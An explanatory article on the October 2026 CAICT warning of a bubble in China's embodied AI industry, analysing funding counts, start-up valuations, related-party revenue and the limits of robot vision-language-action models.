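# The October 2026 warning of a bubble in China's robotics sector

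## What CAICT reported and what it meant by a bubble

On 16 October 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, published a report on the Chinese embodied AI industry. Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a four-legged robot or a humanoid. According to press accounts, CAICT's researchers see the risk of a bubble building up and expect market competition to complete a first shake-out within two to three years. In a shake-out (*chuqing* in Chinese), weaker companies close, merge or are sold.

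CAICT's AI institute wrote the *Embodied AI Development Report (2026)* with Tsinghua University's department of electronic engineering and the Embodied AI Testing Laboratory. According to the release notice, 第一财经's *中国信通院人工智能所联合发布《具身智能发展报告（2026年）》* (2026), on the financial news site Yicai, the Chinese text came out during an industry conference of 14–16 October and the English text on 16 October at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, is preparing standards for embodied AI. Going by the outline in the notice, the doubts about the boom take up one part of a much longer survey, which also covers concepts, a technical framework, business models, testing and standards.

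CAICT is close to government but is not a regulator. 金融界's *信通院报告：具身智能泡沫风险正在积聚，未来两至三年完成首轮出清* (2026), an item on the financial portal JRJ, describes it as a public institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Public institutions in China, such as state-run universities, hospitals and research institutes, do not have a ministry's power to make rules. CAICT also presents this series as research. The foreword to the previous edition, 中国信通院's *具身智能发展报告(2025 年)* (2026) (the first word is CAICT's short name in Chinese), calls it a blue book, a common Chinese label for a research survey of one field. It includes an apology for gaps caused by short time and limited knowledge, and a request for readers' criticism. Unlike a regulation, a blue book imposes no duties, so investors and city governments are free to ignore it.

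MIIT itself promotes the sector. In 2026 it has been running a programme with the agency that oversees state-owned companies to train humanoids and other robots in real workplaces, according to the trade paper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2026). An institute under such a ministry has little reason to exaggerate the sector's troubles, which gives the warning some weight. But the institute is not disinterested, because one of the three bodies that wrote the report is a testing laboratory, and the report expresses hope for better testing, among other things.

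### Which machines the warning covers

In its 2025 edition, CAICT used an ITU standard's definition of embodied AI as AI that is joined to a physical entity, can interact with the physical world on its own, and can adapt to its surroundings. The definition is broad enough to include self-driving cars and drones, both of which the edition discusses at length.

Estimates of the market's size depend on how broadly it is defined. *中国具身智能市场规模将超万亿，产业冷热分化、渐回归理性* (Tong Xin 桐欣, 2026), the fullest news account of the 2026 report, cites a Chinese market research firm that uses the wide definition. The firm put China's embodied AI market at 915 billion yuan in 2025 and expects it to pass a trillion yuan (about $150 billion) in 2026. Morgan Stanley's estimate for humanoid robots alone, reported in The Business Times' *能有多少幸存者？* ("How many can survive?"), is $2 billion in China this year. The trillion-yuan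 figure is about 75 times as large and a poor benchmark for the robot start-ups' valuations, because it mostly covers other kinds of business.

Humanoid robots are one part of embodied AI. They have a roughly human upper body and arms, and stand on either legs or wheels. Two-legged humanoids get most of the publicity, but in the 2025 edition CAICT judged them to be years away from maturity and expected wheeled ones to do useful work sooner. A wheeled base more than doubles a robot's running time on a battery, and the materials for two legs cost about ten times as much as those for a wheeled base on a robot of the same height.

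The warning does not cover conventional factory robots, the arms that weld car bodies or move parts by repeating a programmed motion. China has more of these installed than any other country, according to *Embodied AI* by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank. Tong Xin reports that CAICT's researchers describe this older industry as benefiting from the boom. They say embodied AI brings it extra orders, and established manufacturers are buying robot start-ups, taking stakes in them or setting up their own. Official statistics for the first three quarters of 2026 show output of industrial robots up 29.1% and output of robot reducers, the gear units inside a robot's joints, up 44.4%. Some of that growth depends on the same start-ups that the warning is about. A parts maker that sells to humanoid companies would lose orders in a shake-out even if its older customers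 kept buying as before.

### What CAICT means by a bubble

A financial bubble exists when investors pay more for companies than their likely future earnings can justify. Showing that one exists requires an estimate of those earnings, and for general-purpose robots any estimate is close to a guess. People usually compare investment with current revenue instead. *陸機器人產業有泡沫跡象？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN (聯合新聞網), cites the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu as reporting that Chinese embodied AI companies raised more than 50 billion yuan in the first ten months of 2025, while the leading companies' combined annual revenue was less than 10 billion yuan.

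The gap is wide, but young industries often raise more than they earn, and some eventually earn enough to justify the investment. Rong Guoqiang, general manager of a humanoid robot incubator in Shanghai, makes this objection in The Business Times. Rong argues that measuring today's sales and profits against the industry's long-run trend compares two different points in time. The objection is fair but limited. Investors can't use it to judge what price is too high, and defenders of any young industry could make the same argument, including those whose industry went on to fail.

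In the outlook of the 2025 edition, CAICT wrote that the contradiction between the industry's popularity and its lack of real applications might set off a new bubble. CAICT was comparing the excitement about robots with whether they do work that somebody needs, and the sentence contains no calculation of what any company is worth.

According to *2.2万台出货，不足10天开机*, an opinion column by 摩根商研 (Morgan Shangyan), CAICT's 2026 report places the industry in a period of "inflated expectations". The phrase comes from the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe how hopes for a new technology peak, collapse, and then recover as the technology matures. Gartner calls the low point the trough of disillusionment, but the Chinese name, which the columnist uses, translates as "the trough where the bubble bursts". When a bubble in this sense bursts, many companies can fail while the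 technology goes on improving. This is milder than what a financial analyst would mean by "bubble", and it fits better with the CAICT researchers' other predictions.

The statement that bubble risk "is building up" comes from JRJ, whose item carries a notice that AI generated it from third-party data. Tong Xin, who quotes the report at several points, does not use the word "bubble" and writes of an industry returning to reason. The researchers used the word in the previous edition, so the phrase is quite believable, but it is safer to treat it as JRJ's wording than as a quotation. The forecast of a shake-out is better supported, because Morgan Shangyan attributes it to CAICT in the same terms as JRJ and adds the remark about inflated expectations, which JRJ does not have.

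### The argument of the report

CAICT's researchers describe an industry split into a hot side and a cold side. The hot side includes investment, government support and a steady flow of new models, machines and data sets. JRJ cites 322 funding rounds worth about 93.5 billion yuan (some $14 billion) in the first half of 2026, and the government's annual work report named embodied AI as an industry to foster in both 2025 and 2026. Companies launched 123 new products at the 2025 World Robot Conference and 311 at the next one. On the cold side, according to Tong Xin, several constraints still limit large-scale use and profitability, and there is a visible gap between technical demonstrations and real deliveries.

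JRJ gives the cold side three headings: cold technology, cold applications and cold companies.

The technology heading concerns the AI models that control the robots. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. According to JRJ, CAICT's researchers find that most Chinese companies are still reproducing and adjusting older open models from abroad, including π0 and π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence. They estimate that the resulting base models are about two generations behind the best closed ones. They also say it is uncertain when, or whether, embodied AI will have its "ChatGPT moment", a sudden jump in general ability that attracts a mass of users.

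Tong Xin reports that Wei Liang, a vice-president of CAICT, told the October conference that robots have limited success with complex jobs and cannot manage long ones that require spatial reasoning or steps in the right order. Companies tend to choose pilot projects that are easy to demonstrate and standardise, and then find that a robot that works at one site does not work at others.

The researchers state that real use falls far short of shipments because the technology cannot yet meet customers' needs and the machines are still too expensive to make economic sense. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, almost 300% more than a year earlier. According to JRJ's summary, the robots go mainly to research and teaching, data collection, exhibitions, entertainment, and pilot projects promoted by governments, industrial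 investors and supply-chain partners. Morgan Shangyan, citing the report, puts manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehousing at 5%.

A claim about idle robots has become stronger in the retelling. According to the column, a considerable share of the machines are switched on for fewer than ten days a month. In Tong Xin's version, a considerable share work as showroom receptionists or event performers and stand idle for long stretches between bookings, and some machines are switched on for fewer than ten days a month. Tong Xin's version does not indicate how common those cases are, and it is the safer one to rely on.

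JRJ names the third heading, "company cold", without describing it. It most likely means that the companies are weak as businesses. Tong Xin lists competition among similar products, alongside technology and applications, as one of the industry's challenges, and the researchers' remark about unprofitable business would also fit here. If that reading is right, each problem leads to the next. Factories don't buy the robots because the models cannot handle varied work, the remaining customers want a few machines each for research or display, and too many companies with similar products compete for those customers. The companies cover the shortfall with investors' money for as long as it lasts.

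### The 405 companies

The report counts 405 Chinese companies connected with embodied AI on 8 October 2026. The number comes from an industry map that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, maintains. Tong Xin gives the breakdown by place:

| Province or city | Companies, September 2025 | Companies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 93 | 109 |
| Guangdong | 78 | 84 |
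| Shanghai | 50 | 58 |
| Jiangsu | 35 | 45 |
| Zhejiang | 33 | 39 |
| Rest of China | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 352 | 405 |

The 2025 column comes from the previous edition. The five leading places have 82.7% of the companies, up from 82.1% a year earlier, so the industry's geography hardly changed during a year of heavy investment. Beijing's companies work on AI models, complete robots and data-collection equipment. Guangdong and Shanghai are strong in complete robots and basic components, while Jiangsu and Zhejiang have clusters in robot products, parts supply and industrial uses.

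The total rose by 15% in a year, from 352 to 405, but a looser definition could account for some of the increase. CAICT described the 352 as companies with embodied AI as their core business, while the 405 are companies "related" to it. The text of the older edition also gives Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai a combined share of nearly 50%, but the figures printed beside it add up to 63%.

In the 2026 count, 180 companies work upstream (roughly, parts and software), 257 midstream (finished robots) and 212 downstream (uses of the robots). These figures add up to more than 405 because 191 companies work at two or more stages. The totals imply that 53 of them work at all three, which is a lot for a young industry and fits the complaint that the companies resemble one another.

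Humanoid makers are a smaller group. The Business Times puts them at more than 150, up from a few dozen start-ups several years ago. CAICT expects a shake-out in the wider industry, which also includes model developers, component suppliers and firms that fit robots into a customer's workplace, though headlines about the warning tend to focus on humanoid makers.

### The forecast and what comes after it

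Two to three years from publication is between October 2028 and October 2029. CAICT's researchers expect competition to eliminate companies, and are not announcing that the government will close or merge them. They call this the first round, which implies that they expect others. Neither JRJ nor Morgan Shangyan reports how many companies CAICT expects to disappear or what would count as completing the round, so nearly any run of failures could be taken as confirming the forecast.

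Investors have made similar points more bluntly. James Ong, who runs asset management and private equity at the investment firm CGSI, told The Business Times that the field is very crowded and that only a small part of it will survive. He still thinks robotics is at a very early stage, with most of its growth ahead.

CAICT's researchers take roughly the same view. Tong Xin reports that they expect embodied AI to advance gradually, returning to old problems at a higher level, rather than through a single breakthrough. They see the near term as a time to prove that robots are worth their cost. Over the next three to five years, they expect the industry to grow and build up a network of suppliers and partners, and after that to turn to more general abilities and foreign markets. These dates overlap with the forecast shake-out, so the researchers seem to expect weak companies to drop out while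 stronger ones are already expanding.

Morgan Shangyan goes further and denies that a bubble is bursting. The columnist compares the money put into robotics with what investors lost in the railway manias, which left usable track behind. Component makers are reporting higher profits in 2026 while several robot makers lose money, and the column takes this as a sign that funding has produced factories and engineering skill that will outlast the companies. The argument has some merit, but the component makers' profits are weaker evidence than they look, because their customers include robot companies that depend on investors' money. If that money runs out, orders for joints and gears will fall too, and some of the new factories may not be needed.

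### How the tone changed from the previous edition

CAICT was already critical in the previous edition, dated January 2026. In one heading, it asks readers to take an objective and cool view of the industry's stage of development. Its researchers describe customers who cannot use humanoids because the machines are not capable enough, do not want to because of the cost, and do not dare to because safety rules are missing. Most of the criticisms in the October edition appear in the January one in some form.

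The text around the criticism is more positive. The foreword describes the year with words such as "diverse" and "prosperous". The researchers mention a new bubble in only part of one sentence at the start of the outlook, hedged with "might", and a few pages later they foresee several markets of a trillion yuan each. They give no timetable for a shake-out. They also repeat, without comment, a prediction by Jensen Huang, the founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the ChatGPT moment for general-purpose humanoids was close. In October, according to JRJ, the same institute called that moment uncertain.

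If JRJ's wording is accurate, CAICT went in those nine months from describing a bubble as possible to describing one as already forming. Over the same period, it also became more critical of training centres, where people guide robots through tasks to record data. In January its researchers thought the centres still had to be proven useful. By August, 中国信通院's *具身智能训练场研究报告(2026 年)* (2026), a study of the centres alone, listed their faults: sites that duplicate one another's tasks, limited data output, and no business model that could sustain them.

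## How investors funded and valued the robot companies

Most Chinese robot start-ups are private. Their shares do not trade on an exchange, so a company gets a new valuation only when it sells shares to investors in a funding round. Nearly all the valuations behind the talk of a bubble come from these rounds.

### How a round sets a price

In a funding round, a company issues new shares at a price agreed by its founders and the investors. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new. If investors pay 1 billion yuan for a tenth of a company, its post-money valuation is 10 billion yuan. The other 9 billion is inferred by applying the price of the new shares to the existing ones.

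The American humanoid maker Figure AI is an extreme case. According to *Robots* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant Capital, Figure raised $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $39 billion after shipping about 150 robots. The new investors bought roughly 2.6% of the company. FANUC, the world's largest maker of industrial robots, had a market value of about $36 billion at the time and annual revenue of about $5.5 billion. FANUC's thousands of shareholders can sell on any trading day if they think it is too expensive, whereas only investors who want to buy influence the price in a private round. New investors also tend to get rights that older shareholders lack, such as first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold, and may accept a higher price in return.

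Because the companies have little revenue, investors look at what others have just paid for a similar company. Suppose one start-up raises money at a valuation of 10 billion yuan. A rival with a comparable team can ask for the same, and if it gets 12 billion, the first has grounds to ask for more next time, even if neither has sold more robots. Existing shareholders have little reason to object, because each higher round raises the value of the stakes they report to their own backers. One investor quoted by UDN said that the industry had no real business or consumer customers yet, and that the companies were in effect selling to "LPs", the limited partners who put money into venture funds.

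Fear of missing out adds to the pressure. In June, a partner at a dollar fund shared news of the start-up Spirit AI's 1.5-billion-yuan funding round with the comment "can't afford to play", then deleted the post. The technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) described the post in *具身智能赛道上半年460亿融资，为何七成资金只流向20家公司？* (2026), an article about where the sector's funding went.

Investors may also pay more than they think a company is worth if they expect to sell their shares to someone else at a higher price, usually through a stock market listing. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) attributes the funding boom partly to hopes of such listings, along with progress in large language models and government support. Ten robotics-related companies listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, and another 16 had filed to do so. Caixin's *China’s Embodied AI Boom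 Faces Public Market Test* (2026) reports that by July, about 50 of the roughly 370 embodied AI start-ups that had entered the field in two years were seeking a listing in Hong Kong or on the mainland.

Yinghe Robotics reached a valuation of $500 million before it had released a product. In Chaoyong AI's *具身机器人，凛冬将至* (2026), a person close to an early round at the company said that investors who rush in believe somebody will buy their shares from them, and do not necessarily believe in the size of the market.

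### The first half of 2026

CAICT took its funding figures from IT Juzi, a Chinese provider of investment data. The 322 deals totalled 93.5 billion yuan, an average of about 290 million yuan each. According to JRJ, the 20 companies that raised the most took about 55 billion yuan, or 59% of the total. That is an average of 2.75 billion yuan each in six months.

According to JRJ's summary, funding grew fivefold from the first half of 2025. An independent count from that year supports an increase of about that size. In *资本集体押注具身智能*, a China Securities Journal report, Yang Jie and Zheng Cuiying (2025) cited the robotics research firm GGII's count of 144 deals worth 19.5 billion yuan. Compared with that count, the number of deals and the average deal size both slightly more than doubled, making the total 4.8 times as large.

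Valuations rose just as quickly. According to Yicai, Unitree, AgiBot and Galbot each passed a valuation of 10 billion yuan in 2025. In early March 2026, UDN's *陸七家具身智能獨角獸挺立* (2026) counted seven companies at that level. *Investors Flag Bubble Risks in China's Booming Embodied Intelligence Sector* (Hu, 2026) reported at least 13 by late April, and Yicai counted 22 in mid-July. JRJ reports that CAICT counted 20. The last two counts probably differ because they used different cut-off dates or different definitions of the sector.

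Some of the companies doubled their price between one season and the next:

- AI² Robotics (智平方) went from 10 billion to 20 billion yuan in four months, according to Chaoyong AI.
- Spirit AI (千寻智能) raised nearly 5 billion yuan in four rounds in quick succession, the last of them at a valuation of about 20 billion.
- Galaxea AI (星海图) closed rounds of 1 billion and 2 billion yuan within two months and passed 20 billion, as UDN's *陸具身智能融資回歸理性* (2026) reports.

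A robot company can make real progress in four months, but probably not enough to double its expected lifetime earnings, so a valuation that doubles in that time is hard to justify unless the earlier one was much too low. Wang Huadong, a managing partner at the venture firm Matrix Partners China, said on a podcast that first rounds of several hundred million yuan, at valuations in the billions, had no precedent in Chinese business, even at the wildest point of the mobile internet boom. His remark is harder to dismiss because he led an early investment in Unitree and has benefited from the sector's rise.

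### Why the counts disagree

Other organisations counted the same six months and got very different totals.

| Count | Deals | Total (billion yuan) | Average deal (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT Juzi, used by CAICT | 322 | 93.5 | 290 |
| iiMedia | 172 | 109.2 | 635 |
| Disclosed sums, reported by Huxiu | 288 | over 46 | 160 |

The count of disclosed sums is the easiest to explain, because Huxiu published it on 18 June, before the half-year was over. June was a heavy month for funding, and an industry alliance put the worldwide total for embodied AI at 31.5 billion yuan for that month alone. But timing cannot explain all of the difference between the totals, because in October the brokerage Zhongtai Securities still reported only about 43.8 billion yuan for the half-year.

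Undisclosed amounts probably matter more. Chinese start-ups often announce that they have raised "several hundred million yuan" without giving an exact figure, as the model developer X Square Robot did in September. Anyone compiling a database then has to omit the sum or estimate it. IT Juzi lists only 34 more deals than the disclosed count, but its total is about 47 billion yuan higher. The extra deals would have to average 1.4 billion yuan each to explain the whole difference, so IT Juzi probably also assigns larger sums to many of the deals in both counts.

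iiMedia's figures, which appear in City News Service's *Robotic Dreams Get Too Expensive for Investors*, are odder, with about half as many deals as IT Juzi and more money. The research firm's own summary, iiMedia's *2026年中国具身智能行业发展趋势及典型企业研究报告*, describes the data as calculated by an in-house system and covering the whole supply chain. A wider definition should add deals as well as money, so it cannot explain the gap by itself. iiMedia may have left out small rounds, or included large transactions of another kind, such as takeovers or share sales at a listing.

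Definitions also affect which companies appear to be getting the money. Huxiu counted 33.2 billion yuan, or 72% of its total, as going to makers of complete robots. Zhongtai's total is nearly the same, but Zhongtai counted only 5.6 billion for robot makers and 22.3 billion for developers of robot "brains". Many of the best-funded companies build both a robot and the model that controls it, so they can be counted in either category.

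Journalists sometimes mix the counts without noticing. One UDN article gives IT Juzi's total of 93.5 billion yuan, then puts funding for robot brains at 24.1 billion, "over 50%" of the money. But 24.1 billion is 26% of IT Juzi's total. It would be over half only if the total were 48 billion or less, so the percentage must have come from a different data set.

The growth rate is as uncertain as the total. Compared with GGII's figure of 19.5 billion yuan for 2025, the disclosed count implies that funding rose about 2.4 times, roughly half the increase that CAICT reported. CGTN (2026), using disclosed sums from IT Juzi and another data provider, put first-quarter growth at nearly 60%. Funding clearly rose a great deal, but the "five times" figure is one database's estimate.

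The counts do agree that a few companies got most of the money. In the disclosed count, the top 20 took over 70%, an even larger share than in IT Juzi's. The other 206 companies shared about 12.4 billion yuan, an average of about 60 million each, compared with about 1.65 billion for each of the top 20. In the shake-out that CAICT expects, a company with 2 billion yuan in the bank can survive several years of poor sales, while one with 60 million may need new investors within a year or two.

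### Who invested, and on what terms

Venture funds spread their money across many companies. HongShan, formerly Sequoia Capital China, joined 20 rounds at 14 companies in the half-year, according to Yicai, and GL Ventures, part of the investment group Hillhouse, joined 18 rounds, also at 14 companies. This can be sensible for a fund even if it expects most of the companies to fail, since one very large success would pay for the rest.

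Other investors want more than a financial return. Huxiu reports that industrial companies and local state funds took part in more than 40% of the rounds of 1 billion yuan or more. Manufacturers invest to secure supplies of components, and the delivery company Meituan, which backed seven robot companies, could use robots to carry goods. Local governments offer start-ups sites and orders in exchange for setting up in their city. Investors with such aims may pay a price that a purely financial investor would refuse, so their participation is weak evidence that the valuation is right.

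The fullest account of these arrangements is "The Money Game of Embodied AI", an investigation by Zinan Li, Shen Yuan and Yumeng Xu of the Chinese business outlet LatePost. Ding (2026) translated and summarised it in English in *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*. The reporters describe a common pattern in which a state-owned company buys shares in a robot start-up and the two set up a joint venture to run a training centre. The state company, already an investor and business partner, then becomes a customer by buying robots from the start-up, which books the sale as revenue. In one robot company's prospectus, four of the five largest customers were local governments or bodies linked to the state.

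Revenue of this kind can greatly affect a company's valuation. Huxiu calculated in June that Unitree was valued at about 25 times its 2025 revenue. LatePost mentions a training centre that had bought robots worth 80 million yuan. If investors valued the seller at Unitree's multiple, that order would account for 2 billion yuan of its valuation. The centre later resold some of the robots to schools because it was taking too long to recover its costs. When a leading robot company prepared to list in late 2025, auditors made it exclude some revenue that they considered to come from related parties.

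LatePost's reporters also compared the companies' valuations with their robots' performance. An investment banker told them about a visit in May to a company valued at more than 20 billion yuan, where a robot spent 15 minutes folding a towel and did not finish. At a bearing factory, the reporters watched a robot take 70 seconds to move one bearing from a tray to a bin. An investor who had decided to leave the sector said the business sounded more like "a game of Texas Hold'em" than entrepreneurship if a company had to raise a fortune early to stay in it.

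Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and a few bad demonstrations reveal little about how fast the robots are improving. Ding, who has long argued that China is slow to spread AI through its economy, presents the article as support for that thesis. The account of investors who are also customers is the article's strongest part because it relies partly on a prospectus and on auditors' decisions.

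The reporters also found that companies kept raising money they could not quickly turn into better technology, and much of it sat idle. Unitree spent only 145 million yuan on research and development in 2025. On average, each of the top 20 companies raised enough in six months to cover that budget for 19 years. Most of the others probably spend more than Unitree, since training AI models is expensive, but the comparison suggests that some companies raised money because it was available. One investor quoted by Chaoyong AI advised taking the cash and not worrying about the valuation. This is rational for a founder who expects funding to become scarce.

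### Funding compared with revenue

The usual evidence for a bubble is Huxiu's comparison of more than 50 billion yuan in funding with less than 10 billion yuan in revenue for 2025. The funding figure covers the whole sector for ten months, while the revenue figure covers only the top group of companies for the full year. At the same pace, funding over 12 months would be 60 billion yuan, or at least six times the top group's revenue. Including smaller companies' sales would lower the ratio somewhat.

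The ratio of funding to revenue leaves out the price investors paid for their shares, so even a perfectly measured ratio would not prove that they overpaid. A company that raises 1 billion yuan by selling half its shares is valued at 2 billion, while one that raises the same sum by selling 5% is valued at 20 billion. If the two companies have equal revenue, they have the same ratio, although the second is ten times as expensive.

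CAICT counted 20 robot companies valued above 10 billion yuan, and LatePost found seven above 20 billion, so the group was worth at least 270 billion yuan in mid-2026. If investors want a return of 25% a year for five years, which is not much for such risky companies, the group would have to be worth about 820 billion yuan in 2031. To support that value at FANUC's multiple of about 6.5 times revenue, the 20 companies would need combined sales of roughly 126 billion yuan a year, or about $19 billion.

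That is more than 12 times what the leading companies sold in 2025, and reaching it would take growth of about 53% a year for six years. UBTech, a humanoid maker listed in Hong Kong, grew at that rate in 2025, when its revenue rose 53.3% to 2 billion yuan, according to *人形机器人，进入淘汰赛* (Xu Junhao, 2026). The valuations could be justified, but only if a whole group of competitors grew that fast for six years in a row. The calculation also favors the companies, because it values each one at the bottom of its price band, ignores the shares they will issue in later rounds, and assumes that they will be worth as much per yuan of sales as FANUC.

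Those who defend the prices say that investors are buying a share of a future market. Xu writes that this potential market is worth more than a trillion yuan, and compares today's output with that of the car industry in the early twentieth century. Zhang Yu, a partner at the investment firm Qingzhi Capital, told UDN that mature supply chains and falling costs had made large-scale use realistic. Either argument could justify a high price for one company that goes on to dominate the market, but high prices are much harder to justify for 20 companies with similar products, because they cannot all win the same customers.

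Repeat orders from customers with no stake in the seller would be better evidence. There was little such evidence at the end of 2025, when Goldman Sachs visited nine Chinese suppliers of robot parts. The suppliers were generally planning capacity for 100,000 to a million robots a year, but none confirmed a large order or a firm date for mass production. Profit margins matter too. Dobot, a listed maker of robot arms that has moved into humanoids, doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026, while its loss grew from 41 million to 108 million yuan.

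Existing shareholders' asking prices are also informative, since sellers have no reason to ask for less than they think they can get. In late October, after new funding had fallen sharply from its August level, the Securities Times reported that holders of shares in some embodied AI companies were offering them at 65 to 80% of the last round's valuation. Chaoyong AI cites a larger discount, with sellers offering old shares at a valuation of 12 billion yuan while few investors would join a new round at 22 billion. Some discount is normal, because old shares usually carry weaker rights. City News Service also points out that an asking price is not a completed sale, and that early investors can still profit when selling at a discount. But a discount of nearly half is more than weaker rights would normally explain, and it suggests that some of the people who know these companies best did not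 expect the last valuation to hold.

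## What robot AI models can and cannot yet do

Investors who value a start-up with little revenue at 20 billion yuan are mostly betting on its AI. Chinese robots can already sprint, dance and do backflips, but few can do an ordinary job in an unfamiliar place. Doing so depends on the AI model that controls the robot's body. In Reuters' *Founder of Chinese startup Spirit AI says robot brains set for 2027 breakthrough*, Gao Yang, the company's chief scientist, calls this "brain" the weakest link in the machine.

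### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model works in a loop. On each pass it takes in the latest camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and usually the current position of the robot's joints. It cuts the images into small patches and converts both the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. A vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text what cups and sinks look like, combines these lists. The final stage converts the result into movement, for example a new angle for each joint. The motors carry out the movement, and the cameras take new pictures for the next pass.

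The models differ most in the final stage. OpenVLA, which American researchers released openly in 2024, divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and predicts the movements one after another, much as a chatbot predicts words. This method is slow. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Resource-constrained Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Zhou, Sun and other Chinese academics, puts OpenVLA's speed at about six movements a second on a high-end gaming graphics card.

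Physical Intelligence took a different approach with π0, also in 2024. It added a smaller network that starts with random numbers and refines them in a few rounds into a short sequence of smooth movements. The survey lists a rate of up to 50 movements a second on the same card. But the robot carries out part of each sequence before the model processes a new image, so it may react late if something slips.

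Developers train these models mainly by imitation. A person guides a robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements. During training, the model predicts the movement that followed each image, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to bring the prediction closer to what the person did. According to Zhou and colleagues, OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 recorded robot runs, and π0's used more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Another company can then fine-tune an open model by training it further on recordings of its own robot and task.

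Early results were impressive for their time. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, beat a Google model about eight times its size by 16.5 percentage points in success rate across 29 tasks. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model controlling robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data.

### Why small changes cause failures

A model trained by imitation learns which movements went with which images in its recordings. A heavier cup, a shinier table or a camera at a new angle can create a situation that the recordings don't closely match. A new task can be harder still, because the robot may have learned every movement it needs but not the order.

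Small errors also build up. If the gripper stops a centimetre too far to the left, the next image differs slightly from anything in the recordings, so the next prediction is a little worse. Because skilled demonstrators rarely make such mistakes, the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from them. Some newer data sets, such as AgiBot World, deliberately include recoveries.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in August that many models come close to 100% success in a fixed setting after enough training, but that the rate drops sharply if the object or the surroundings change slightly, the China Securities Journal reported. Errors of centimetres or even millimetres are enough to spoil a grasp. A robot may seem to have almost grasped an object, but "that final small margin of error, it cannot correct", he said in Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment'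 in about two to three years* (2026).

Published test scores seem to confirm this. Huxiu's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026) contrasts success rates above 97% on LIBERO, a simulated test that uses fixed scenes, with much lower scores on other tests. AgiBot's GO-2 scored 47.4 on VLABench, and another Chinese model, Being-H0.5, succeeded 53.9% of the time on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. These scores come from different models on different tests, so the gap partly reflects harder tasks.

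ZR-0, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Renmin University released in June 2026, scored 97.8% on LIBERO and 69.3% on RoboCasa's humanoid tasks, according to OhmyNews' *지푸AI 로봇, 인간처럼 성장하는 모델 발표* (2026). On a third simulated test, it scored 88.7% in tidy scenes and 88.0% in randomised ones. The difference may be small because its training included similar variation. This suggests that developers can prepare a model for the kinds of change they anticipate, but real homes and factories also contain changes that nobody anticipated.

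### The two-generation gap

According to JRJ, CAICT's researchers see most Chinese companies reworking older open models, including OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. JRJ's summary does not define a generation, so it is unclear how serious a gap of two generations is.

If each product release counts as a generation, two generations took Physical Intelligence only about 13 months. It released π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025 and its successor, π*0.6, in November 2025. A company that builds on π0.5 in late 2026 is using an 18-month-old design.

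A generation can also mean a new way of learning, which matters more commercially. A company that fine-tunes an older model usually needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations for each new job. The American start-up Generalist reports that its GEN-1.5 model completed about 60% of simple tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, according to Reuters' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves. Now comes the race for brains* (2026). A 60% success rate is too low for a factory, but a robot that starts at that level needs much less preparation for each customer.

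Several Chinese models count against the claim:

- X Square Robot has published research in which robots pick up handling skills from one video of a person, without retraining for each task.
- ZR-0 scored 76.0 on a real robot arm, 8.2 points more than π0.5.
- Kairos-4B, an open model from the Shanghai start-up ACE Robotics, ranks above Nvidia's Cosmos 3 on public tests, as Reuters' *ACE Robotics chairman says robot brains will have 'ChatGPT moment' by end of 2027* (2026) reports. It is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, for example after the robot moves.

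X Square's work is the best counterexample because it concerns the same ability as GEN-1.5. ZR-0's lead is weaker evidence because its developers compared it with π0.5, an open model that was 14 months old, so ZR-0 could still be behind the best closed models. Kairos-4B's ranking is also against models that outsiders can test. CAICT's claim was about most companies, so a few strong exceptions do not refute it. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant whom Reuters interviewed, says American laboratories set a demanding standard but considers China's best start-ups credible competitors.

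Chinese companies' own claims to first place deserve some suspicion. In *揭秘具身智能的榜单生意链* (2026), the journalist Wang Huiying counts more than 20 active rankings and describes a dispute over one of them, RoboArena. On 3 June, the same day it announced a 1.5-billion-yuan funding round, Spirit AI said its Spirit v1.6 model had come first there, ahead of Nvidia and Physical Intelligence. People in the industry then went through the 310 public test records and found that two accounts, both registered in late May, had supplied 72% of the scores. One of them reported a 97% win rate for Spirit's model over 179 tests, while Nvidia reported no wins for it in 21 tests. RoboArena's organisers removed the suspicious data, and the model disappeared from the main ranking. The records do not prove that Spirit AI arranged the scores, but investors who relied on the ranking that day were using bad data.

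### Success rates and speed in 2026

Exhibitors at the August 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing showed robots dancing less and working more. Two arms from X Square sorted parcels of random size, shape and weight without human control, at up to 1,816 an hour. A Galbot robot folded clothes while visitors interfered, and the Hong Kong news site HK01 reports that it usually picked the garment up again and carried on. The start-up Moqi (墨奇智能) gave a 15-minute demonstration of housework, according to UDN. These demonstrations are better than a rehearsed dance because the robots had to respond to unpredictable events. But each company chose its own task, and the parcel figure is a peak rate. JD.com has more than 3,600 warehouses where it could use robots, but Zheng Xiaodan, who runs embodied AI at its retail arm, told the China Securities Journal that they still need to become faster and more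 accurate.

Long jobs are difficult partly because of simple arithmetic. If a job has ten steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself ten times:

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98.3% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

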